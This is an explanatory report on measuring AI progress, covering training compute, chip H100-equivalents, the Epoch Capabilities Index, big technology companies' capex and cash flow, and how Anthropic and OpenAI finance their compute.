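# Tracking the inputs to AI progress: financing, chips, algorithms and open-weight releases

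## What the inputs are and how they are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make them from four inputs: money, computing hardware, algorithms and data. The models have improved largely because developers keep increasing or improving these inputs. Analysts measure the inputs to explain past progress and forecast what comes next. Many of the published measurements come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021.

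Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon use profits and borrowed money to buy AI chips and build data centers, which power, cool and connect the chips. A data center that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, so part of today's spending won't produce working machines until later. The machines supply computing power, or compute, which a developer divides among experiments, training new models and inference (running finished models for users). Algorithms and data determine how capable a model the developer gets from a given amount of training compute. The developer can then publish the model for download, sell access to it, or keep it in-house. Revenue from inference helps pay for the next round of chips.

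Several companies usually share this chain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains, while Google DeepMind gets an allocation from its parent company. When Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, Amazon records an investment and Anthropic records an operating expense, so adding the two figures counts the same chips twice.

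### Terms and units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Nvidia rates its H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so one H100 at full rated speed would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 operations in a day. Epoch puts the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At full rated speed, that equals 2.9 million H100-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A real run needs more chips or more time, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data and because developers do much of the arithmetic at higher precision, where the H100 is slower.

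Language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, the developer refines it with worked examples, ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Training compute covers both stages in principle, but companies publish little about the second. A newsletter article from Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a growth trend.

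To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, counts as 0.66 H100e, and Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter a great deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new Inference Performance Index, dated November 9, 2026, that includes them. The choice of unit changes the measured growth rate considerably. Capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year by the new index, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times, according to a November 18 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

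Capital expenditure (capex) is what a company spends on assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. It is measured in dollars per quarter or year. A run rate scales a figure from a recent period up to a full year, so a company with $1 billion of revenue in its latest month has a run rate of $12 billion, regardless of what it earned over the past twelve months.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, although the developer may keep the training data and code private. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or its partners control, and outsiders reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), if at all. Epoch AI labels each model accordingly. For example, the table behind its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5 under "API access" and "Closed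 weights". A developer can also train its own model, open or closed, on the outputs of somebody else's stronger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT for 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

### Growth arithmetic

Most of these series grow by a roughly constant factor each year. If a quantity grows g times a year, it grows g^(t/12) times in t months. Setting that equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

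doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

For g = 5, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. For g = 2.5, it is 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or 9.1 months, which Epoch rounds to 9. Some authors prefer to give growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a growth factor of g a year is log10 g OOMs a year.

| Epoch AI series, November 2026 | Growth per year | Doubling time | OOMs per year |
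|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 20.9 months | 0.17 |

Growth factors multiply and OOMs add, which allows a quick check of one series against another. Epoch estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, training compute should grow 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2 times a year, close to the 5 in the table. The check is rough because Epoch's compute trend starts in 2020 and its price trend starts in 2023.

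Small differences in a yearly growth rate compound quickly. Epoch's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 6.0 and 4.6 months. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,000-fold at the lower rate and nearly 7,800-fold at the higher one.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms and better data let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. To express both kinds of progress in one number, researchers multiply them:

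E = A × C

C is training compute in FLOP. A is efficiency relative to a chosen base year, in which A = 1. E is effective compute, the FLOP the developer would have needed with base-year methods.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in the base year. A year later, it trains another with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, using new methods that need a third of the compute for any given result, so A = 3. Effective compute is then 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifteen times the base-year figure. That is an increase of 1.18 OOMs, with 0.48 from efficiency and 0.70 from compute.

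C is a physical quantity that somebody could in principle log, but researchers have to infer A by comparing models of equal capability. Their published estimates of A's yearly growth differ by more than a factor of 100. The identity also treats A as the same at every scale of training. If a new method saves more compute in large runs than in small ones, A depends on C, and an analyst who ignores this will credit new methods with gains that came partly from using more compute.

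### Stocks, flows and estimates

A stock is an amount at one moment, such as all the AI chips in the world on a given date. A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips sold in a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a stock of more than 15 million H100e in cumulative capacity. Quarterly additions to that capacity are a flow, which grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024.

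The stock and the flow can grow at different rates even when they describe the same chips. If the industry installs 1 million H100e in its first year, 2.5 million in its second and 6.25 million in its third, and retires nothing, the flow grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The stock goes from 1 million to 3.5 million to 9.75 million, so it grows by a factor of 3.5 and then 2.8. If installations stayed at 6.25 million in the fourth year, the flow would not grow, but the stock would still rise by 64%.

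Annual totals and run rates differ in a similar way. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly at 2.7 times a year, its rate at the end of 2024 was about 1.6 times the year's average, or $4 billion a year. Epoch AI allows for growth that came late in 2025 and estimates about $3.6 billion, with a 90% interval of $2.7 billion to $4.5 billion. Dividing by an assumed price of $1.95 per H100e-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with an interval from 145,000 to 298,000. The spending totals came from reporting, while Epoch supplied the growth curve and the price.

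Most compute figures are of this mixed kind. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity for the end of 2025, and Epoch used Nvidia's sales mix to convert this to 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, a difference of about a third, so the close agreement for 2025 does not show how precise such estimates usually are.

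Training compute is even less certain for many models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that papers often don't report it directly, so Epoch estimates it from the model's design and data or from the hardware and the length of the training run. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* graded its records as accurate within a factor of 3 ("Confident"), 10 ("Likely") or 30 ("Speculative"). Epoch later redefined the grades by 90% intervals, according to its *Changelog*. A chart of training compute can therefore mix figures reported by developers with estimates that may be off by a factor of 30 in either direction.

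### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The chain ends in capability, which has no natural unit. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Each benchmark is informative only for a while, because at first every model scores near zero, and a few years or even months later every new model scores near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to a June 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *Overview*.

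The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They adapted item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. Even if nobody has run models X and Z on the same benchmark, results for a third model that shares some benchmarks with each can link them. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − D)))

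where θ is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how quickly scores rise around that point: going from 20% to 80% takes 2 ln 4 / α points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the index compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI one of 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150 the expected scores are 59% and 72%.

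Epoch estimates θ, D and α for all models and benchmarks together, from the scores alone. It uses no release dates or compute figures, so a steady rise in the index over time comes from the scores rather than an assumption in the fit. The equation depends only on the difference between θ and D, so Epoch can choose the zero point and the size of a point. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks by least squares. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a 90% interval, and it includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

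As Epoch AI stresses, an ECI score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other ECI scores. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The doubling formula does not apply to this growth because it is measured in points added, not as a multiple like growth in compute. When the index began, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the research nonprofit METR. If that relation still held, 14 points a year would mean that task length doubled about every 4.3 months.

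Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. OpenAI's o3-pro scores 148.75 in one of Epoch's tables and 147.51 in another. Differences of that size are well within the margin of error. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6, but both intervals run from about 159 to 164 or 165, so the difference is too small to rank the two models.

The assumption that one number can represent capability is false, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and the question is how much that matters. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on Epoch's software-engineering index. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separates fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic ability and older question-answering tests. The single number works well for a rough ordering of models. *Messier* (2026), a corpus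 of agents' results on many benchmarks, produces a ranking of 74 models with a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. However, a rank correlation tests only the order, not whether 10 points mean the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

Developers can also tune models to score well on benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more. If so, the ECI understates the gap between open and closed models.

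### Who publishes what

Epoch covers more links of the chain than any other source. Its databases include more than 3,200 AI models, with estimates of training compute where possible; data centers, tracked through satellite images and building permits; and the sales, owners and users of AI chips. Some of its pages are older than others. One summary still lists an Amazon site in Indiana, with 700,000 H100e, as the largest known AI data center, while *Trends in AI* lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million. Other publications often reuse Epoch's data, so two reports that agree may rely on the same estimate.

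There are other scales for capability. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes an Intelligence Index of models and compares the services that run them. Its *Testing inference at all system scales* describes how it also tests hardware for speed, cost and power use. METR publishes models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these horizons.

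University groups contribute surveys such as Stanford's yearly AI Index, which cites Epoch's research. They also contribute the Arena leaderboard, which began at Berkeley and ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, repeated its analysis with Arena's ratings and with the Artificial Analysis index in place of the ECI. The two results it reports for this check did not change direction.

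Market researchers estimate figures that companies do not disclose. TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm, covers memory prices, chipmakers' market shares and server shipments. SemiAnalysis estimates chip prices and runs an open test of inference hardware, which its *About InferenceX* describes. Such firms sell much of their work and often do not fully explain their methods, so outsiders can seldom check individual figures.

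Company filings are the most reliable source for money, but they contain little information about chips. Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter, split into compute and networking. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this revenue was $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion was compute, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data. Dividing the total revenue rather than the compute revenue by the price of a chip would overcount chips by 13%. Cloud companies report capex and operating cash flow in their filings. From these figures, Epoch projected in June 2026 that the combined cash capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

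## Reading the big technology companies' investment figures

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The total comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' results. Anyone can build such a series because all four file quarterly accounts with the US securities regulator. However, the companies define capex differently, their fiscal years end in different months, and they do not report how much of the money goes to AI.

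### Building the series

An analyst first has to choose which companies to count. The four above are the usual core, and Epoch AI adds Oracle. Including smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave can mean counting the same chips twice. Microsoft rents capacity from CoreWeave, and if it records the contract as a finance lease, the chips appear in both companies' capex.

A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase. The tenant records the full value of the asset at the start but pays for it over many years. Microsoft includes finance leases in the capex it announces but leaves out operating leases, which are ordinary rentals. Cash capex covers only what a company paid for property and equipment during the quarter. Epoch AI takes it from machine-readable tags in the filings, using "PaymentsToAcquireProductiveAssets" for Amazon and "PaymentsToAcquirePropertyPlantAndEquipment"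 for the others. Cash capex is the right measure for comparing spending with income, but a series meant to track new capacity should include the leases.

The choice of capex measure can greatly change the growth rate. Microsoft's capex including finance leases was $45.2 billion in the September quarter, up 30% in a year. Its cash capex was $39.4 billion, up 103%, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). The gap between the two measures, which reflects leases and the timing of payments, therefore fell from about $15.5 billion a year earlier to $5.8 billion in 2026.

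Accounting changes can also alter reported capex when physical investment stays the same. In July 2026, Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. A lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life, so a 15-year lease that previously qualified may now be an operating lease, which is excluded from capex. Microsoft adjusted its 2026 capex forecast to about $175 billion solely because of this change.

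Microsoft's and Oracle's fiscal years don't match the calendar year. Microsoft's ends in June, so it calls July to September 2026 the first quarter of fiscal 2027, and its quarterly figures only need relabeling. Oracle's quarters straddle the calendar ones, so Epoch assigns each to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. Annual totals are easier to get wrong. FactSet (2026) put the capex of all five companies at more than $690 billion for fiscal 2026, which is less than four of them plan to spend in calendar 2026. This is partly because Microsoft's and Oracle's fiscal years ended before the second half of the calendar year, when spending was higher.

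Analysts rely on remarks in earnings calls to separate spending on chips from spending on buildings. Alphabet attributed about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure to servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and 35% to data centers, which last seven to 40 years. In July, it had split its full-year plan into 60% for servers and 40% for data centers and networking, according to S&P Global (2026). The two splits are not comparable because the July one counted networking with data centers and the third-quarter one counted it with servers.

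Microsoft divides its capex into short-lived assets, mainly processors, and long-lived ones. The Taiwanese news site udn reports in *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* that the short-lived share rose from 50% to about 75% in a year. Some of that rise may come from the change in accounting, because Microsoft's finance leases have mostly been for large data center sites.

Estimating the AI share is the least certain step. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimated that about 75% of the five companies' 2026 capex would go to AI. Applying that share to the third-quarter total for four companies gives $158 billion.

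Amazon's capex needs special care because it also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, or 65%. Fitzgerald's text gives "over 73%", which does not match his own figures. Counting only AWS for Amazon and all capex for the other three companies gives $183 billion, or 87% of the total. This probably overstates AI spending, since all four also buy equipment for ordinary computing.

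### The third quarter of 2026

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Change in a year | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Capex forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | Negative | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | −$9.07 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | +$18.6 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | Negative | $135–145 billion |
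| Total | $210.2 billion | +84% | Negative (estimated below) | $720–740 billion |

Some of this growth reflects higher prices. Microsoft told investors in July that more expensive components had raised its capex, so capacity has probably grown by less than 84%.

Alphabet's free cash flow was also negative in the second quarter, at −$5.9 billion. That was the first such quarter in its 22 years as a public company, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Data centers, inventory for the AI chips Alphabet sells to customers, and a European Commission fine all contributed to the third-quarter outflow. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Capex up to September includes none of this spending.

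Microsoft had expected to spend more than $50 billion in the quarter but spent less, which it blamed on other companies delivering computing capacity late. It cut its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* treats this as a delay rather than a retreat, and notes that electricity shortages and local opposition have slowed several data center projects. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects capital spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027 as the late capacity arrives.

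Subtracting what a company has already spent from its forecast is a useful check. Alphabet spent $132 billion by the end of September, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the fourth quarter, well above its third-quarter figure. Meta has $49 billion to $59 billion left. Fitzgerald's total for the four companies so far this year is just over $515 billion, which implies about $179 billion for Amazon. Amazon's forecast would then leave only $41 billion for the fourth quarter, about half of what it spent in the third. Part of the reason may be that Amazon's forecast is for cash capex, while Fitzgerald includes finance leases. Unless this difference explains the low figure, Amazon will have to cut its spending sharply or exceed its forecast.

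### Which year Microsoft's $170 billion covers

Reports differ on which period Microsoft's $170 billion forecast covers. The udn article first assigns it to the fiscal year ending in June 2027 and later to calendar 2027. Martin writes only "this year" in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*.

Microsoft's October figure covers calendar 2026, since it revises the $175 billion that the company gave explicitly for that year on its July call. Microsoft's spending is also consistent with a calendar-year total. It spent $118.1 billion from January to September, according to udn's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, and expects to spend more than $50 billion from October to December, which adds up to about $170 billion.

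The other readings do not fit what Hood said. If the forecast covered fiscal 2027, Microsoft would have about $75 billion left for the first half of 2027, or $37 billion a quarter. That would be a steep fall, but she expects spending to accelerate in those months. If it covered calendar 2027, the average would be $42.5 billion a quarter, less than Microsoft spends now.

### Testing the cash-flow forecast

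In June 2026, Epoch forecast that capex would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter. It fitted exponential trends to the results of the four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, was growing 23% a year, while cash capex was growing 70%. When the two are equal, the companies' combined free cash flow is zero.

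Microsoft's free cash flow in that quarter was positive, while Amazon's, Alphabet's and Meta's were negative. Amazon (2026) headlines its cash flow for the past twelve months (an outflow of $42.4 billion) rather than for the quarter, so an estimate of the total has to work from annual figures. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $150.6 billion for the twelve months to June and $62.4 billion for the twelve months to September. The later period drops the third quarter of 2025 and adds the third quarter of 2026. Therefore, in billions of dollars,

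FCF(Q3 2026) = FCF(Q3 2025) + 62.4 − 150.6 = FCF(Q3 2025) − 88.2

For their combined free cash flow to stay positive in the third quarter of 2026, the four companies would have needed more than $88.2 billion of it in the third quarter of 2025. They generated $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025, an average of $52 billion a quarter. If the third quarter of 2025 was about average, their combined free cash flow a year later was roughly −$36 billion. Including Oracle, whose capex already exceeded its operating cash flow on Epoch's trends, probably makes the total lower. Capex had therefore almost certainly overtaken operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, as Epoch forecast.

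Epoch's dates for individual companies were less accurate. It projected Alphabet's crossing for around the first quarter of 2027 and Meta's for around the third, but both had negative free cash flow well before then. Free cash flow can turn negative for one quarter before the underlying trends cross, and Alphabet had its fine and inventory to pay for. Combined free cash flow could also turn positive again temporarily, because Amazon collects a lot of cash in the fourth quarter. Epoch found that the combined crossing moved between the second and fourth quarters of 2026 depending on where the cash-flow trend started.

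A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable. Amazon reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, in the same quarter. Capex reduces free cash flow immediately but reduces profit gradually, through depreciation. For example, $60 billion of servers with a six-year life reduces profit by $10 billion a year.

### Bonds, shares and borrowing costs

Companies that spend more cash than they generate can use their savings, borrow or sell shares. The Decoder reports that by mid-2026 Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon had sold bonds. FactSet describes a similar move toward debt, new shares and large leases across all five companies. Even Microsoft intends to raise more money when it considers the timing favorable, Hood said in October (udn, *微軟財報／Azure雲端強勁成長48% 自由現金流高於預估…盤後股價漲*).

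The need for outside money may grow. Analysts cited by The Next Web (2026) forecast that the five companies' yearly capex will rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their cash flow will rise by about $340 billion. Their combined free cash flow would then be $194 billion lower in 2027 than in 2025. Borrowing that amount at an illustrative 5% would cost $9.7 billion a year in interest, about a third of Amazon's operating income in the third quarter alone.

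Cash-flow statements list money raised from new debt separately from repayments. Net borrowing is the difference between the two. Counting only new bonds overstates it, because some of them replace old ones. To judge a company's borrowing costs, an analyst can compare the yield on its bonds with the yield on US government bonds of the same maturity. A wider gap means that lenders see more risk in the company, whereas a rise in both yields means that borrowing costs have risen generally.

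Interest is still a small expense for Microsoft. It expected its interest payments, including those on data center leases, to exceed its interest income by about $100 million in the September quarter. Its operating income was $45.9 billion. Smaller cloud companies are more exposed to interest costs. Rising rates have made investors worry that firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which Microsoft depends on for capacity, will find borrowing too expensive. AI developers also borrow money themselves.

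### Why the forecasts for 2027 differ

TrendForce forecasts that nine companies will spend more than $1.5 trillion on capex in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are Alphabet's Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Bank of America forecasts about $1.16 trillion, close to the analysts' consensus of roughly $1.1 trillion in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone. The consensus for 2026 is $777 billion, which is $37 billion to $57 billion more than those four companies plan to spend, so it probably includes at least one more company, most likely Oracle.

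TrendForce starts from a larger base than the consensus, $957 billion in 2026, and assumes faster growth, 60% rather than 42%. If its nine companies increased their spending by only 42%, they would spend $1.35 trillion in 2027. The larger base explains about $255 billion of the difference from the consensus, and the faster growth about $176 billion. TrendForce recently raised its growth forecast from 50%, which added $96 billion to its 2027 total.

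None of the four companies has given a firm number for 2027. Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". The udn article on Microsoft's shortfall reports that Alphabet itself forecasts more than $300 billion for 2027, but the article's quote from Alphabet's finance chief contains no figure. She promised details with the fourth-quarter results. Oracle expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and to fall in fiscal 2029.

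Such forecasts can change quickly. The consensus for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web. A similar rise in the 2027 consensus would put it above TrendForce's figure.

### From dollars to gigawatts

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. Epoch AI counts only the computing equipment's power capacity toward the gigawatt and assumes that the data center uses Nvidia's GB200 systems throughout. Nvidia's own figure is about $50 billion per gigawatt.

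The middle of the four companies' forecast for 2026 is $730 billion. If 75% of this is for AI, they will spend $548 billion, which would pay for

548 / 38 = 14.4 gigawatts

At Nvidia's figure, the same money would pay for 548 / 50 = 11.0 gigawatts. The higher cost reduces the answer by 24%, whatever the budget. The AI share matters about as much:

| Cost per gigawatt | AI share 75% | AI share 87% |
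|---|---|---|
| $38 billion | 14.4 GW | 16.7 GW |
| $44 billion | 12.4 GW | 14.4 GW |
| $50 billion | 11.0 GW | 12.7 GW |

The middle row uses an earlier Epoch AI estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The estimate falls to about $30 billion per gigawatt if the gigawatt refers to the whole facility, since cooling and other overheads use some of the power. Dividing by this lower figure would give 18 gigawatts for the same data centers. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a breakdown by the research firm Bernstein in which shares of 3% to 4% correspond to $1 billion to $1.2 billion, implying a total of $30 billion to $33 billion.

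With the up-front cost spread over the life of the equipment, a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year in Epoch's model, including only $0.9 billion for running the site. Servers account for 60% of the yearly cost, or $5.1 billion. Epoch counts 24% of the servers' purchase price as a cost each year, which implies that they make up about $21 billion of the original $38 billion. The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the computing equipment lasts. It is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

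The 14.4 gigawatts are what the money could buy, but the capacity that opens in 2026 will be different because construction takes time and some of this year's chips go into buildings that the companies paid for earlier. Dividing capex by the cost of a complete data center also gives too few gigawatts if companies rent buildings under operating leases. When Microsoft fills a rented building with its own chips, the chips count as capex but the building does not.

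## Tracing how AI developers pay for their compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so their revenue, share sales and borrowing have to pay for much of what the cloud companies build. Outsiders pieced these payments together from press reports and occasional company statements until October 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator to sell shares to the public. It added third-quarter results on November 2, and its shares began trading on November 19. OpenAI has published no such accounts. It filed confidentially in June and may list in 2027, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*.

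### Grading the sources

*AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes how Epoch AI grades figures on revenue, funding and spending. "Confident" figures are specific and come from an official source. "Likely" figures come from credible news reports with inside sources, and "Uncertain" figures come from weaker sources or vague claims. A stock-market filing deserves more trust than other company statements because errors in it can lead to lawsuits. Even so, Anthropic's third-quarter figures are unaudited, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

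Good press reports can come close to the figures in later filings. According to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, The Information reported in December 2025 that Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year's revenue was $4.5 billion. The filing later showed revenue of $4.59 billion.

The claim that Anthropic took on $71 billion of chip-lease debt in 60 days belongs in the lowest grade. Its source, Park's *Anthropic SPVs Stack $71 Billion in Chip-Lease Debt in 60 Days* (2026), appears to be machine-written and adds a completed $35 billion deal to a preliminary $36 billion one. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* had already described a chip lease of about $36 billion in June, so the total may count one deal twice. Park's article, from late August, also puts Anthropic's run rate at $19 billion, although it had passed $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI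 compute?* (2026).

### Revenue, cash and compute spending

Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, twice its revenue for the year. Of the two figures, only the run rate indicated what the company could soon afford. Epoch AI calls the run rate "annualized revenue" and distinguishes it from annual recurring revenue, which leaves out one-off sales.

| Anthropic, billions of dollars | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
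|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

The first-quarter figures come from subtracting the second quarter from the first half. The compute figure for the third quarter takes another step. Income Magazine, relaying CNBC, reports that compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months. In billions of dollars, that implies

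2025, first nine months: 14.4 / 3.29 = 4.4

2026, first nine months: 4.4 + 14.4 = 18.8

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion of this in the first half, which leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter. On November 18, Epoch AI published a matching estimate of nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year. It also found that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Its annualized spending rose 91-fold in the roughly 3.1 years from mid-2023 to the middle of the third quarter of 2026. That is a growth factor of 91^(1/3.1) = 4.3 a year, which is consistent with Epoch's rate.

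The same method can test the press figure of $6.8 billion for Anthropic's cloud compute in 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned 67 to 69 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025. Its revenue that quarter was $2.05 billion, so its compute cost about $3 billion. Compute for the full year cost about $7.4 billion. The press figure was 8% lower, possibly because it covered only cloud bills.

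OpenAI still spends more than Anthropic. It has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year through the fourth quarter, it will reach about $33 billion for 2026. If both companies' growth rates hold, Anthropic would catch up around the end of 2027.

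OpenAI's revenue has to be estimated from weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion on an annualized basis, which leaves about $37 billion for OpenAI. Any error in the combined figure or Anthropic's figure carries over to this estimate.

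In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill went to running models for paying users, and most of the rest went to training and research, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. After paying to run models for those users, Anthropic had 85 cents of each dollar of revenue left, or 66 cents after also paying for marketing and commissions to companies that resell Claude.

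Anthropic's third-quarter loss had two main causes. The company ran short of capacity and spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion.

Net loss is a poor guide to a developer's need for cash. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The charge came mainly from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, and Anthropic had to record that increase as a loss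 under accounting rules. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, and its capital expenditure was only $482 million.

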